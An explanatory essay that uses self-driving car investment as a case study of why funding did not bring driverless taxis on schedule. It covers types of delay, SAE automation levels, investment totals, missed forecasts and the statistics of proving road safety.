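# Self-driving car investment as a cautionary case: when money runs ahead of capability

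## The question and the terms it needs

Forecasts of new technology often assume that a surge of investment brings a technology sooner, because it pays for more engineers, equipment and trials. Self-driving cars, in which software replaces the human driver, are the usual counterexample. Investors had put an estimated US$100 billion or more into them by 2021, according to a 2023 article in The Conversation, but the driverless cars that companies had promised for about 2020 did not arrive on time. Driverless taxis now run at scale in a limited number of places. Waymo, the self-driving arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, completes more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 US metropolitan areas, according to company figures in UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*.

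"Sooner" can mean by a given date, or earlier than would have happened without the money. The prediction that money would bring driverless taxis by 2020 was wrong. The claim that driverless taxis arrive earlier with US$100 billion than without it is harder to test, because nobody can observe the world without the money. A missed date is weak evidence against that claim, since the money may have saved ten years when the companies had promised to save twenty. The driving case can show which parts of the work went faster when money arrived and which did not, but only if we look at each part of the delay separately.

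### Three kinds of delay

A technology can miss its expected date for any of three easily confused reasons. In a capability delay, the system cannot yet do the task. In a proof delay, the system can do the task, but nobody has shown this well enough for people to rely on it, or a regulator has not yet allowed it. In a cost delay, the system works and is legal, but the business loses money.

The 2023 article in The Conversation gives bad weather, wildlife crossing the road and highway construction as examples of what causes a capability delay in driving. Software that can handle an ordinary commute but not a deer or a closed lane still needs someone at the wheel.

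Detroit in 2026 is closer to a proof delay. Waymo's cars had been in the area since the previous November, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026). The company mapped the streets, fitted its software to the local lighting and traffic arrangements, and spent months driving with a person on board. In October 2026 it began tests with nobody at the wheel. Waymo employees will be the first to ride, and Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, expects the service to open to the general public early in 2027. Through all these months Waymo was carrying paying passengers without drivers in other cities, so the basic ability to drive was not what Detroit was waiting for. (Some of the wait may still have been about capability. Detroit has real winters, and Waymo is bringing in a newer generation of its system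 there that can operate in wintry conditions.)

Until a company has gathered the evidence that its software is safe enough, it is hard, even inside the company, to tell a capability delay, in which the software does not quite work, from a proof delay, in which it works but the company cannot yet show it. A company that is raising money also has an obvious reason to describe the delay as a proof delay.

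A cost delay is easiest to see in the price of the car. Waymo does not publish the figure, but Abuelsamid estimates that the company pays $140,000 to $150,000 for each finished Jaguar in its older fleet and $60,000 to $70,000 for each Ojai, the van that is joining it. In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week, or roughly 130 rides per car per week. If a car lasts five years, the Jaguar costs a little over $4 per ride and the Ojai a little under $2, excluding cleaning, charging and insurance. These figures depend heavily on the assumed lifespan. The difference matters on a short city fare, and it is unrelated to how well the software drives.

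### Levels of automation, and the line that matters

Engineers classify driving software using six levels, numbered 0 to 5, from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. The level depends on who does the driving, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what appears on it. It describes the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip.

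| Level | What the software does while switched on | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road and must take over at any moment, perhaps without warning |
| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions | Need not watch, but must take over when the software requests it |
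| 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions, and brings the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails | Rides |
| 5 | Does the same wherever a typically skilled person could drive | Rides |

In an interview for *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (Brooke and Visnic, 2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, described a "very bright line" between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the software may miss things, such as a load falling off the truck ahead, without giving any warning. The person in the seat is therefore still driving, even with both hands free. Wendling rejected the marketing term "Level 2-Plus" because if a car drives itself "except sometimes it screws up", the person has to supervise it the whole time.

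For the question of money and speed, a slightly different distinction, between supervised and driverless driving, is more useful. In supervised driving, software drives while a human in the car watches and must be ready to take over. In driverless operation, also called rider-only, the car travels on public roads with no human in it who can take over. Level 2 features in private cars are always supervised, and a Level 4 system is meant to run driverless. Level 3 fits neither description, since the person may look away but has to be there. *Levels of Automation*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, summarizes Levels 0 to 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Levels 4 and 5 as "system drives, you ride." According to NHTSA, no car with Level 4 or 5 technology is on sale to American consumers, so members of the public who want a driverless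 ride have to hail one.

The levels are a poor gauge of progress for two reasons that follow from SAE International's own rules. First, the manufacturer assigns the level according to what it intends the finished feature to do, and SAE International states that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. A prototype intended to reach Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it and takes over when necessary. A company can therefore truthfully announce "Level 4 testing" for years with a person at the wheel of every car. Second, a level means little without knowing where the system works. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades because nothing gets in their way. An outsider can check whether anyone in the car can take over and which roads the system works on.

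### A ride in Nashville

A self-driving system's operating domain consists of the roads, areas, speeds and weather in which it is allowed to drive itself. (Engineers call this the "operational design domain", or ODD.) When Waymo's service opened in Nashville in April 2026, for example, it covered about 60 square miles around downtown, which did not include the zoo. According to UA.News, Waymo was extending the area south in October to include it. SAE International points out that a company may also set such limits for business reasons, such as expected revenue or how much risk it will accept, so they don't necessarily show what the software can do.

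Our visitor's car arrives with nobody in the driver's seat. Before Waymo opens in a city, it normally puts a safety driver there, a person paid to take over when the software fails.

In remote assistance, staff at a distance advise a driverless car when it requests help. SAE International illustrates this with a car that stops because an object in its lane appears too large to drive over. A worker looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. The software still does the steering and braking. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) adds that the software keeps processing sensor data while it waits, so the car can move on without an answer if the wind blows the bag away. According to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo says the average wait for advice is a matter of seconds and the software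 can disregard the advice.

Remote assistance differs from remote driving, in which the distant worker steers and brakes. Wendling gives the example of a double-parked van that a car can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. The system counts as Level 3 if the worker steers around the van with a joystick, which is remote driving, and as Level 4 if the worker sends instructions and the software carries out the manoeuvre. Waymo told US senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had never driven its cars remotely on American roads. A US-based team can make a stopped car creep forward at 3 km/h to clear a traffic lane, but Waymo said the team had done so only in training.

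Not everyone accepts that the helpers stay out of the driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman observes that the vehicle could always be in charge of the driving task, as Waymo states, while somebody else performs part of it. He has a point, because SAE International lists recognising objects among the subtasks of driving, and the worker who identifies the bag has recognised an object. SAE International treats the software, by definition, as doing the whole task even when a person advises it. Wendling acknowledges that the standard "is a convention" and "could be other than it is".

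A better reason to treat the Nashville ride as driverless is that a remote assistant cannot catch the same errors as a safety driver. A safety driver can brake for a cyclist the software has missed, but a remote assistant starts work only when the software sends a request, and Waymo told Markey that these staff do not watch the cars to spot trouble. Without a safety driver, the software has to be right whenever it does not register a problem, so removing the driver is much harder than reducing how often the driver intervenes.

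The step also changes the economics by reducing the number of staff needed per car. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, or roughly one for every 43 vehicles in its fleet. Some of those vehicles are always parked or charging, so the number on the road per agent is somewhat lower. With safety drivers, Waymo would need at least one person for each car in service.

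### Input-limited, idea-limited and serial work

Whether money shortens a delay depends on what is holding up the next step. A technology is input-limited when the next step is known and requires mainly things money can buy. It is idea-limited when the next step requires a method or discovery that nobody yet has. Insulin was first idea-limited, then input-limited. Before researchers in Toronto isolated a usable extract in 1921 and 1922, no amount of money could have bought a treatment that kept children with type 1 diabetes alive for long, because nobody knew how to make one. Afterwards the problem was processing enough animal pancreases, which drug companies solved by building plants and hiring people.

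Money still helps with an idea-limited problem because it pays for more people to try more approaches, which raises the chance that one of them works. But it can't guarantee success by a given date, since nobody can schedule a discovery.

A third obstacle, the serial step, can hold up a project even when every step is known and paid for. A serial step must finish before the next can start, so parallel spending cannot shorten it. In Detroit, Waymo had to map the streets before it could test on them, and it ran its cars with people on board before running them empty. A larger budget lets the company work on several cities at once, and it opened Denver in the summer of 2026 while exploring Minneapolis, Chicago and Montreal, but more money would do less to speed up the opening in Detroit. More test cars would collect miles faster, but if the company wants evidence from a Detroit winter, it has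 to wait for winter.

Most real projects are a mixture, and the proportions change over time. Building the cars is now almost purely input-limited. Waymo is expanding a plant in Mesa, Arizona, so that it can fit out tens of thousands of vehicles a year. Opening a city is largely serial. Rare events are harder to classify. If driving more miles and fixing each fault as it turns up is enough to handle them, they are input-limited, though possibly very expensive. If the software needs a better way of learning to handle situations it has never met, they are idea-limited until somebody finds one.

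The Conversation estimated in 2023 that safe autonomous vehicles were "about 80% developed", with the last 20% increasingly difficult. Such a percentage makes sense for a half-built bridge, because engineers can list the remaining work, but nobody had such a list for driving software in the 2010s. An investor who read "80%" as a share of a known total would have expected the rest to take about a quarter of the time already spent, without good grounds.

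## How much was spent and what was promised

### Where the US$100 billion comes from

Journalists who repeat the US$100 billion figure disagree about what kind of money it is. The Conversation describes it as venture capital, which outside investors put into young companies. According to The Week, "auto and tech giants" such as Google and General Motors spent it between 2010 and 2021. Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #22*, a newsletter for car enthusiasts, describes it as research and development spending. These can't all be right, since a carmaker pays for its own research mostly from car sales, not from venture capital.

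The Hagerty newsletter took the number from Chafkin's *Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere* (2022), a Bloomberg Businessweek article that drew on a report by the consultancy McKinsey. Eight months earlier, the Washington Post had run Zipper's *Companies are racing to make self-driving cars. But why?*, which also attributes a figure of more than $100 billion over the previous decade to McKinsey. Zipper does not name the report. The best candidate is McKinsey's *Mobility's future*, which has data up to October 2020.

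In that report McKinsey counted nearly $330 billion of investment since 2010 in companies working on self-driving, connected cars, electric vehicles or "smart mobility" (mostly ride-hailing apps). Self-driving and smart mobility together received $206 billion. Ride-hailing received $83 billion, which McKinsey describes as over 80% of smart mobility, so smart mobility received between $83 billion and $104 billion. That leaves $102 billion to $123 billion for self-driving technology, which is consistent with "more than $100 billion".

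The match is only an inference, because McKinsey has published two other totals slightly above $100 billion, and neither covers self-driving alone. One, in McKinsey's 2017 *111 Mrd. US-Dollar seit 2010*, covers all new mobility technology. The other, also in *Mobility's future*, covers 17 technologies, including batteries.

Even if the inference is right, most of the $102 billion to $123 billion did not go to companies building driverless cars. McKinsey's self-driving category includes $51 billion for semiconductors and $36 billion for components of advanced driver-assistance systems, which help a human driver brake or keep to a lane. Subtracting both leaves $15 billion to $36 billion. *Start me up* (Holland-Letz, Kloss and colleagues, 2019), an earlier edition of the count, gives a more direct figure of $13.5 billion invested in self-driving software and mapping between 2010 and February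 2019, out of $220.6 billion for all mobility.

McKinsey builds these totals from databases of disclosed deals, including venture rounds, private-equity stakes and purchases of whole companies, so "venture capital" is too narrow a label for them. Across all mobility investment, venture and private-equity firms supplied 65% of the money, technology companies 28% and carmakers 7%.

The totals also leave out what companies spend on their own engineers and test cars. Carmakers spent more than $200 billion in-house on the same four trends from 2014, but about 80% of that went to electric vehicles, leaving at most about $40 billion for self-driving. The omission matters more for Waymo, which now leads the field. Google funded it without outside investment until 2020, so the totals exclude its funding for most of the decade.

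The other widely repeated total, nearly $80 billion, has a bigger problem. It comes from the Washington think tank Brookings, whose *Gauging investment in self-driving cars* (2017) added up the announced value of more than 160 deals between August 2014 and June 2017, using English-language press reports, company filings and a venture-capital database. The report presumed that the true total was significantly higher because companies need not disclose their in-house research. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Investment in Self-Driving Vehicles Near $80 Billion in Past 3 Years* (2017) points out that more than half of the total was one deal, the chipmaker Qualcomm's $47 billion purchase of NXP, the largest supplier of chips to the car industry.

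Qualcomm's purchase of NXP collapsed in July 2018 because of the trade dispute between the United States and China (Dobush, 2018, *What the Failure of Qualcomm's NXP Bid Means for the Chip Industry*). The next largest item in Brookings' total was Intel's $15.3 billion purchase of Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology. Without these two deals, the total falls to between $14 billion and $18 billion.

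An acquisition is also a poor measure of development work even when it goes through, because the price goes to the previous shareholders and hires no engineers. (It may still speed things up indirectly, since people are keener to found and fund self-driving companies if they expect someone to buy them.)

Executives surveyed for McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* estimated that a robotaxi programme needs more than $5 billion before its first commercial launch, about double what respondents had said in 2021. By this rough measure, the $100 billion would have paid for up to twenty launches. At the end of 2021, Waymo was the only company in the United States offering the public rides with nobody at the wheel. Some of the gap is due to programmes that failed or were still in development, but some of the money was never spent on robotaxis.

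The total has kept growing. McKinsey's *The road ahead for mobility investment* puts disclosed investment in "autonomous" technology since 2010 at $231 billion, but McKinsey has since redrawn its categories, so not all of the increase is new money. McKinsey's *Looking under the hood* (2025) reports that investment across mobility as a whole peaked at the end of 2021.

It is reasonable to say that by 2021 investors had put more than $100 billion into self-driving and its suppliers, mostly chips and driver-assistance parts, and that companies had spent an unknown amount more in-house. Nobody outside the companies knows how much went into making cars drive without a human, and any claim about how little progress each dollar bought depends on that number.

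### Dated forecasts

The promises are easier to establish than the spending. Most of the best-known ones were made between 2015 and 2019 and set a target year no more than five years away. Mark Fields, then Ford's chief executive, told CNBC in 2017 that cars with "no gas pedal, no steering wheel" would be on the streets within a predefined area by 2021, according to Quartz's *The inevitable future of self-driving cars isn’t what you think* (2019). In *Moving forward* (2016), Darrell West, a Brookings vice president with no product to sell, also gave 2021 as the year.

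The table adds two forecasts from a survey of 75 industry executives in 2021, which appears in McKinsey's *What’s next for autonomous vehicles?*

| Date and speaker | Forecast | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, Chris Urmson, head of Google's self-driving project | His team would make sure that his 11-year-old son did not need a driving licence | About 2019 | Missed |
| 2015, Elon Musk, Tesla | Complete autonomy in about two years | 2017 | Missed |
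| 2016, Darrell West, Brookings | Driverless cars would "move into the marketplace" | 2021 | Partly met: the public could hail one near Phoenix, but not buy one |
| 2016, John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft | Most Lyft rides would be in self-driving cars | 2021 | Missed; Lyft had sold its self-driving unit by then |
| 2016, Zimmer | Private car ownership would "all but end" in major US cities | 2025 | Missed |
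| 2016, Musk | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| 2017, Mark Fields, Ford | Cars without pedals or a steering wheel, in a predefined area | 2021 | Missed; Ford withdrew its funding from Argo AI, its self-driving partner, in 2022 |
| 2017, General Motors | A robotaxi service at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Missed; its Cruise unit opened driverless rides to the public in 2022 |
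| 2018, Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans for its fleet | Early 2020s | About 4,000 vehicles in late 2026 |
| 2019, Musk | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed; there were none |
| 2021, surveyed executives | Level 4 highway driving in private cars | 2024 or 2025 | Missed; no such car is on sale in the United States |
| 2021, surveyed executives | Robotaxis at scale | 2026 or later | Holding up so far |
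| 2022, General Motors, Geely and Mobileye | Self-driving cars for individuals to buy | This decade, perhaps 2024 | 2024 missed; the decade is still open |
| 2025, Musk | Tesla robotaxis available to about half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed; the service covered two metropolitan areas, with Tesla staff in the cars |

Musk's forecasts stand out because he kept pushing the date later. In 2016 he called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem", according to The Week, and for a decade he usually said the finished product was two years away or less. Tesla has since started carrying some passengers with nobody supervising in the car. Listeners could safely have discounted his dates after 2017. Zimmer, by contrast, changed his mind and said in 2022 that the technology would not replace drivers for at least another decade.

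Waymo's row differs from the others because the company was announcing vehicle orders and wrote "up to" before both numbers. It had the option to buy 82,000 cars and now runs about a twentieth as many. Jaguar said at the time that its 20,000 cars could serve a million trips a day, while Waymo now provides 500,000 rides a week, or about 70,000 a day. Unlike most companies in the table, Waymo did deliver the technology, but its 2018 plans were still more than ten times too high on both measures.

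Public forecasts are a biased sample of what people thought. A company that expects to need fifteen years has little reason to announce it, while one raising money or recruiting engineers benefits from naming an early date. McKinsey found slight evidence of this in its 2021 survey, in which respondents from start-ups expected Level 4 highway driving sooner than those from traditional companies did.

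### Was there a consensus of optimism?

The Brookings researchers wrote in 2017 that there was debate about how long wide deployment would take but consensus that it was a matter of "years rather than decades". That claim is weaker than any date in the table, because someone who expected driverless taxis in 2026 would have agreed with it.

There were also many sceptics, especially after the first deadlines began to slip. Brookings (2020) likened the "vocal naysayers", who doubted that the technology would ever improve road travel much, to a speaker who told BBC listeners in 1937 that aviation had no major innovations in sight. Potomac Institute's *Autonomous Vehicles* cites a 2019 article reporting that experts thought self-driving vehicles carrying passengers were at least ten years away, and perhaps several decades. That forecast also failed within about a year, when Waymo opened its driverless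 service near Phoenix to the public in October 2020. The same institute cites industry executives who in 2021 expected the transformation to take 30 years, and it is too early to judge that forecast.

Better evidence about private opinion comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Early in 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He later made about a dozen similar bets because, as he recalled, everyone he talked to disagreed with him. Some had the harder condition that the service could handle more than half of the commutes in each city, allowing for bad weather and for trips that start or end outside its area.

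Christiano put the probability at 60% in April 2016, at 50 to 60% in mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018. He lost the bet. When the deadline came, he thought only Phoenix clearly qualified, with San Francisco close behind. Cruise was also carrying passengers in several cities, but its waiting lists and restricted hours made it hard to count those cities.

The people who took the other side of Christiano's bets worked in technology, universities and the self-driving industry. Almost all of them thought his 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars told him it seemed crazy. Christiano concluded that the story of wild overoptimism did not match what he had seen. He thought the people who told it were relying on company valuations, vague headlines and Musk.

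This is one man's recollection, seven years later, of conversations with people he happened to know, and anyone who thought the odds were above 50% had no reason to bet against him. But that selection effect would not easily explain why the people closest to the work were the most doubtful. If insiders had been as optimistic as their employers were in public, he should have found some who agreed with him.

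Christiano judged that his 60% estimate had been too high, though losing does not show that it was foolish, since things with a 60% chance fail to happen four times in ten. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field, and he thought that with more experience he would have said 30 to 40% on the same evidence. He also thought that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

In 2023 he made a new forecast, giving a 50% chance that within 2.5 years, by January 2026, a member of the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the fifty largest US cities. If the service also had to cover half of all commutes, he gave the same chance of it happening within 3.5 years. He warned that he had raised these estimates by half a year and a full year, respectively, within a minute of first posting them.

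Phoenix already counted toward Christiano's total when Waymo dropped its waiting lists in San Francisco in June 2024 and Los Angeles in November 2024. Waymo then opened in Austin in March 2025, Atlanta in June 2025 and Miami in January 2026, bringing the total to six. In February 2026 it began taking selected riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. That made ten metropolitan areas, but Orlando is too small to be among the fifty largest cities, so the total for Christiano's purposes was nine. Nashville became the tenth when it opened in April 2026.

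Other ways of counting move the date by a few months. San Jose and Mesa are both among the fifty, and counting them separately from the San Francisco and Phoenix services that cover them makes the date earlier, in February. Leaving out cities where Waymo was still admitting riders by invitation makes it later. On any of these counts, a forecast that Christiano revised within a minute was off by months, while Musk was off by years in the same period. The harder condition is probably still unmet in several cities, such as Nashville, where the opening area covered only about an eighth of the city.

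The original bet did not require large cities, so Orlando counts and the condition came true in February 2026, about two years and seven months late. Christiano had allowed a little over seven years, and it took ten. He was too optimistic, as the experts already thought, but his error was much smaller than the word "overhyped" suggests.

### What the money says about belief

If many insiders were doubtful, the large potential revenue, rather than confidence, may explain the size of the investment. McKinsey's *The trends transforming mobility’s future* estimated that revenue from self-driving vehicles in cities could reach $1.6 trillion a year in 2030, more than twice the combined 2017 revenue of Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen.

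Suppose an investor in 2018 took this number at face value. If a tenth of the revenue were profit, and a company were worth ten years of its profit, the whole industry would be worth $1.6 trillion in 2030, and a company with a tenth of the market would be worth $160 billion. An investor who wanted a return of 15% a year and was certain to own that company in 2030 should pay about $30 billion for it in 2018. If getting there costs $5 billion, the investment breaks even at a one-in-six chance of success. An investor who thought driverless taxis had a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 could therefore sensibly fund a programme they expected to fail.

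The result depends heavily on the size of the market. With half the revenue, the break-even probability rises to one in three, and with a sixth, the investment would not break even at any probability. So an investor had to be optimistic, but possibly about the value of driverless taxis rather than when they would arrive.

Carmakers also spent because they feared being left behind. The Brookings researchers noted that every major manufacturer wanted to be early or at least to avoid a competitive disadvantage. For a company whose existing business would suffer if a rival succeeded, an investment like Ford's $1 billion commitment to Argo AI works partly as insurance, which can be worth buying even if the company thinks that success is unlikely.

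The announced totals for some deals included money due years later or only if conditions were met. In 2018 Honda committed to Cruise $750 million in shares and $2 billion spread over 12 years, an odd schedule given that the product was expected the following year. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, announced $2.25 billion for Cruise the same year. According to Holland-Letz and colleagues, SoftBank would pay $900 million at closing and the other $1.35 billion only when the cars were ready for commercial use. It never paid the $1.35 billion. In 2022 General Motors bought out SoftBank's stake and invested that amount itself.

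## Why rare failures take so long to find, fix and rule out

SoftBank made its second payment to Cruise conditional on the cars being ready for commercial use, but an investor can learn very little about readiness from a test ride. In about 2014 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car. It drove perfectly, and he thought the product was very close. He went on to lead Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a podcast interview from October 2025, he said he is now "very unimpressed by demos".

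A short ride can't show whether a self-driving car is safe, because even a bad one goes several miles between serious mistakes. A car that makes a dangerous mistake every ten miles on average has a 37% chance of finishing a ten-mile ride without one. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the research organisation RAND, gives the 2013 rates for American drivers as about one reported crash per 530,000 miles and one death per 92 million. The car that finished its ride without a mistake might need to become 50,000 times more reliable to match those drivers on crashes alone.

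Most miles are also easy. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) points out that a company can pile up "low value" miles on empty roads, where no other road user challenges the software. The danger comes from unusual situations, of which there are a great many kinds. Suppose the software handles 1,000 kinds of situation badly, and each comes up once in a billion miles. Together they would cause one failure per million miles. After 20 million miles, a company would have met about 20 of the 1,000, and fixing all 20 would remove 2% of the danger.

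### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the work between the demo and the product a "march of nines". Software that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each added nine cuts failures tenfold. In his experience, "every single nine is the same amount of work." He recalls that the team added two or three nines during his five years at Tesla.

At that pace, going from a failure every ten miles to one every 530,000, an improvement of nearly five nines, would take 8 to 12 years. This is only an illustration, because Karpathy doesn't define what the software does 90% of the time, isn't sure whether it gained two nines or three, and was describing one company. Waymo opened its driverless service near Phoenix about six years after his ride, sooner than this estimate, but in a small operating domain that leaves out many of the rare situations.

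There is also no obvious reason why each nine should take the same amount of work. A failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many miles to turn up, so the work per nine stays constant only if testing becomes ten times more productive at each step, through bigger fleets or better tools. If that stops happening, later nines take more work. But a new method might add several nines at once.

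Outsiders have tried to track progress through disengagements, the occasions when a safety driver takes over, which California makes public. According to *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017), disengagements are about 100,000 times as frequent as deaths, a gap of five nines, so a lower disengagement rate is far from being evidence of a lower death rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) adds that treating disengagements as a safety measure gives companies a reason to improve the number instead of the car. Better software probably also makes safety drivers more trusting and less alert, so they may fail to take over when they should.

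### Where 275 million miles comes from

Kalra and Paddock worked out how far a fleet would have to drive, without killing anyone, to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. If every mile is alike, the chance of driving n miles with no death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which for a very small F is almost exactly e^(−Fn). A clean record is convincing only if a car as dangerous as a human driver would be unlikely to achieve it. For a confidence level C of 95%, that chance has to be 5% or less. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

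n = −ln(1 − C) / F

To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US rate in 2013, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That distance is about 3 divided by the death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years.

Even a car that is safer than human drivers will often fail the test. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance, so a car exactly as safe as they are has only a 5% chance of passing. A car with half the human death rate passes 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes 74% of the time. Showing that a car is only slightly safer than human drivers takes far more driving. If its true death rate is 20% below the human rate, a company needs about 11 billion miles to have an 80%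 chance of proving the difference. If it is 5% below, the company needs 215 billion.

These distances looked absurd in 2016, when Google had 55 test cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At that pace, it would cover 275 million miles in about two years. Across all its cities, Waymo counts 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, so it must have passed RAND's 275 million in July.

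But 275 million miles is enough only if the fleet has no deaths. Under Kalra and Paddock's general formula, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. *Are Automated Vehicles Safer than Manually Driven Cars?* (2019) notes that one or two deaths can greatly change a small fleet's record. A single death in 20 million miles, for example, is a rate of 5 per 100 million, more than four times the human rate.

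So it matters a lot which deaths count. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after another car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The human figure of 1.09 includes every road death regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. It also has to adjust the human figure upwards, because when two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts that death against the miles of both cars, while a robotaxi fleet's rate counts it against the robotaxi's miles alone. Waymo makes the same point about crashes in general, which involve 1.8 vehicles on average.

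### Whether money was the constraint

Test miles are cheap by the standards of this industry. At 25 mph, 275 million miles is 11 million hours of driving. If a safety driver costs $30 an hour, which is an assumption, that comes to $330 million. Other claims cost more or less:

| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles | 100 cars driving nonstop | Safety drivers at $30 an hour |
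|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes no more frequent than for humans, none observed | 1.6 million | 1 month | $2 million |
| Reported injuries no more frequent, none observed | 3.9 million | 2 months | $5 million |
| Deaths no more frequent, none observed | 275 million | 12.5 years | $330 million |
| Deaths no more frequent, one observed | 435 million | 20 years | $520 million |
| Deaths less frequent, if the car is truly 20% safer | 11.3 billion | 518 years | $13.6 billion |

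The $330 million is less than 7% of the $5 billion or more that executives in McKinsey's survey estimated for a first robotaxi launch, and about 0.33% of the $100 billion. A company could finish the 275 million miles in one year with about 1,250 cars, which would add $190 million at $150,000 each. Only the last row would cost more than a single well-funded company could pay.

Yet Waymo claimed only about 20 million miles by 2021, according to *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for a safety architecture for driverless cars. At the same assumed wage, those miles cost $24 million in drivers' time. Alphabet could have paid for ten times as many. The most likely explanation is that Waymo didn't think more miles were worth much while it was still changing the software.

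Supervised miles are also weaker evidence of safety than they appear in the table. When a safety driver brakes in time, the company has to work out afterwards whether the software would have crashed. A supervised fleet's clean record therefore depends partly on the company's own reconstructions. The clearest evidence comes from cars without a driver, so a company gathers most of its proof after deciding that the car is safe enough to run without one. Kalra and Paddock anticipated this problem and concluded that it may be impossible to establish safety before the public starts riding.

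### Evidence that expires

According to *Certified Control*, any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from past miles. Taken literally, this makes the 275 million miles almost unreachable. Suppose a company updates its software every three months and drives 33.3 million miles on each version without a death. By the RAND formula, each version's record rules out only death rates above 9 per 100 million miles, about eight times the human rate.

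That is too strict, because a new version usually has most of the old one's abilities. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which miles driven on old software might still count as evidence. Many self-driving cars have a simple safety system, separate from the learned software, that can bring the car to a stop. If that system prevents most deaths, the car's overall death rate could stay about the same while the learned parts change. They regard this as a first approximation, since new software makes new mistakes that the simple system then has to catch. The company has to judge how much of the evidence still applies after an update, and it has an interest in launching.

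A fatal failure makes this worse because the company has to redesign whatever went wrong, and Zhao and colleagues note that the redesign could make the earlier data on deaths obsolete. Waymo evaluates each release with a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that no unreasonable risk remains, instead of relying on accumulated miles to approve it. It uses its crash statistics as a check afterwards.

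Federal agencies have investigated Waymo's cars for illegally passing school buses, including about 20 reported incidents in Austin, according to bzh.life's *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в США*, a Ukrainian news report that draws on TechCrunch. A fix has to work for more than the buses in those reports. It has to handle a bus at dusk or one half hidden by a truck, without making the car wait behind every empty bus parked at a depot. The company then has to check that the change hasn't caused other faults. Engineers can work on many faults at once, but each one has to be found, fixed and retested in that order.

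### What can stand in for road miles

In simulation, the software drives through a computer model of traffic, often rebuilt from recordings of real drives. This is the most useful substitute for road testing because it deals with both the rarity of failures and the need to retest whenever the software changes. A child running out from behind a parked car may come up once in millions of road miles, but a simulator can produce it thousands of times, with the child a little faster or the road a little wetter. Engineers can also rerun every old scenario in days. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) treats simulation as necessary because of the RAND numbers.

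Engineers can also stage dangerous situations on a closed track, which tests the real sensors and brakes. Waymo (2023) combines its road data with track-style collision-avoidance tests and reconstructions of past fatal crashes, with its software replacing one of the drivers. In the collision-avoidance tests, Waymo compares the software with a model of a sober driver who is looking at the hazard, which is a higher standard than the average driver.

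Neither method shows how often each situation comes up on real roads, so nobody can convert a simulator pass rate into deaths per mile. Simulated pedestrians do only what their programmers or the recorded data make them do. Reconstructed fatal crashes show how human drivers fail, but software may fail in other ways. Waymo's testing beforehand did not prevent its cars from passing school buses.

Zhao and colleagues show how to estimate the number of road miles such evidence could save. Suppose that simulation and engineering checks leave an assessor 90% sure, before any road testing, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. For the remaining 10%, they assume the car is only just more dangerous than a human driver, which is the hardest case to rule out. The odds start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles have to improve the odds by a factor of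 about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million, a saving of three-quarters. An assessor who starts only 10% sure needs the odds to improve by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. But it would be hard to justify 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver from simulation, especially if the car's developer built the simulator.

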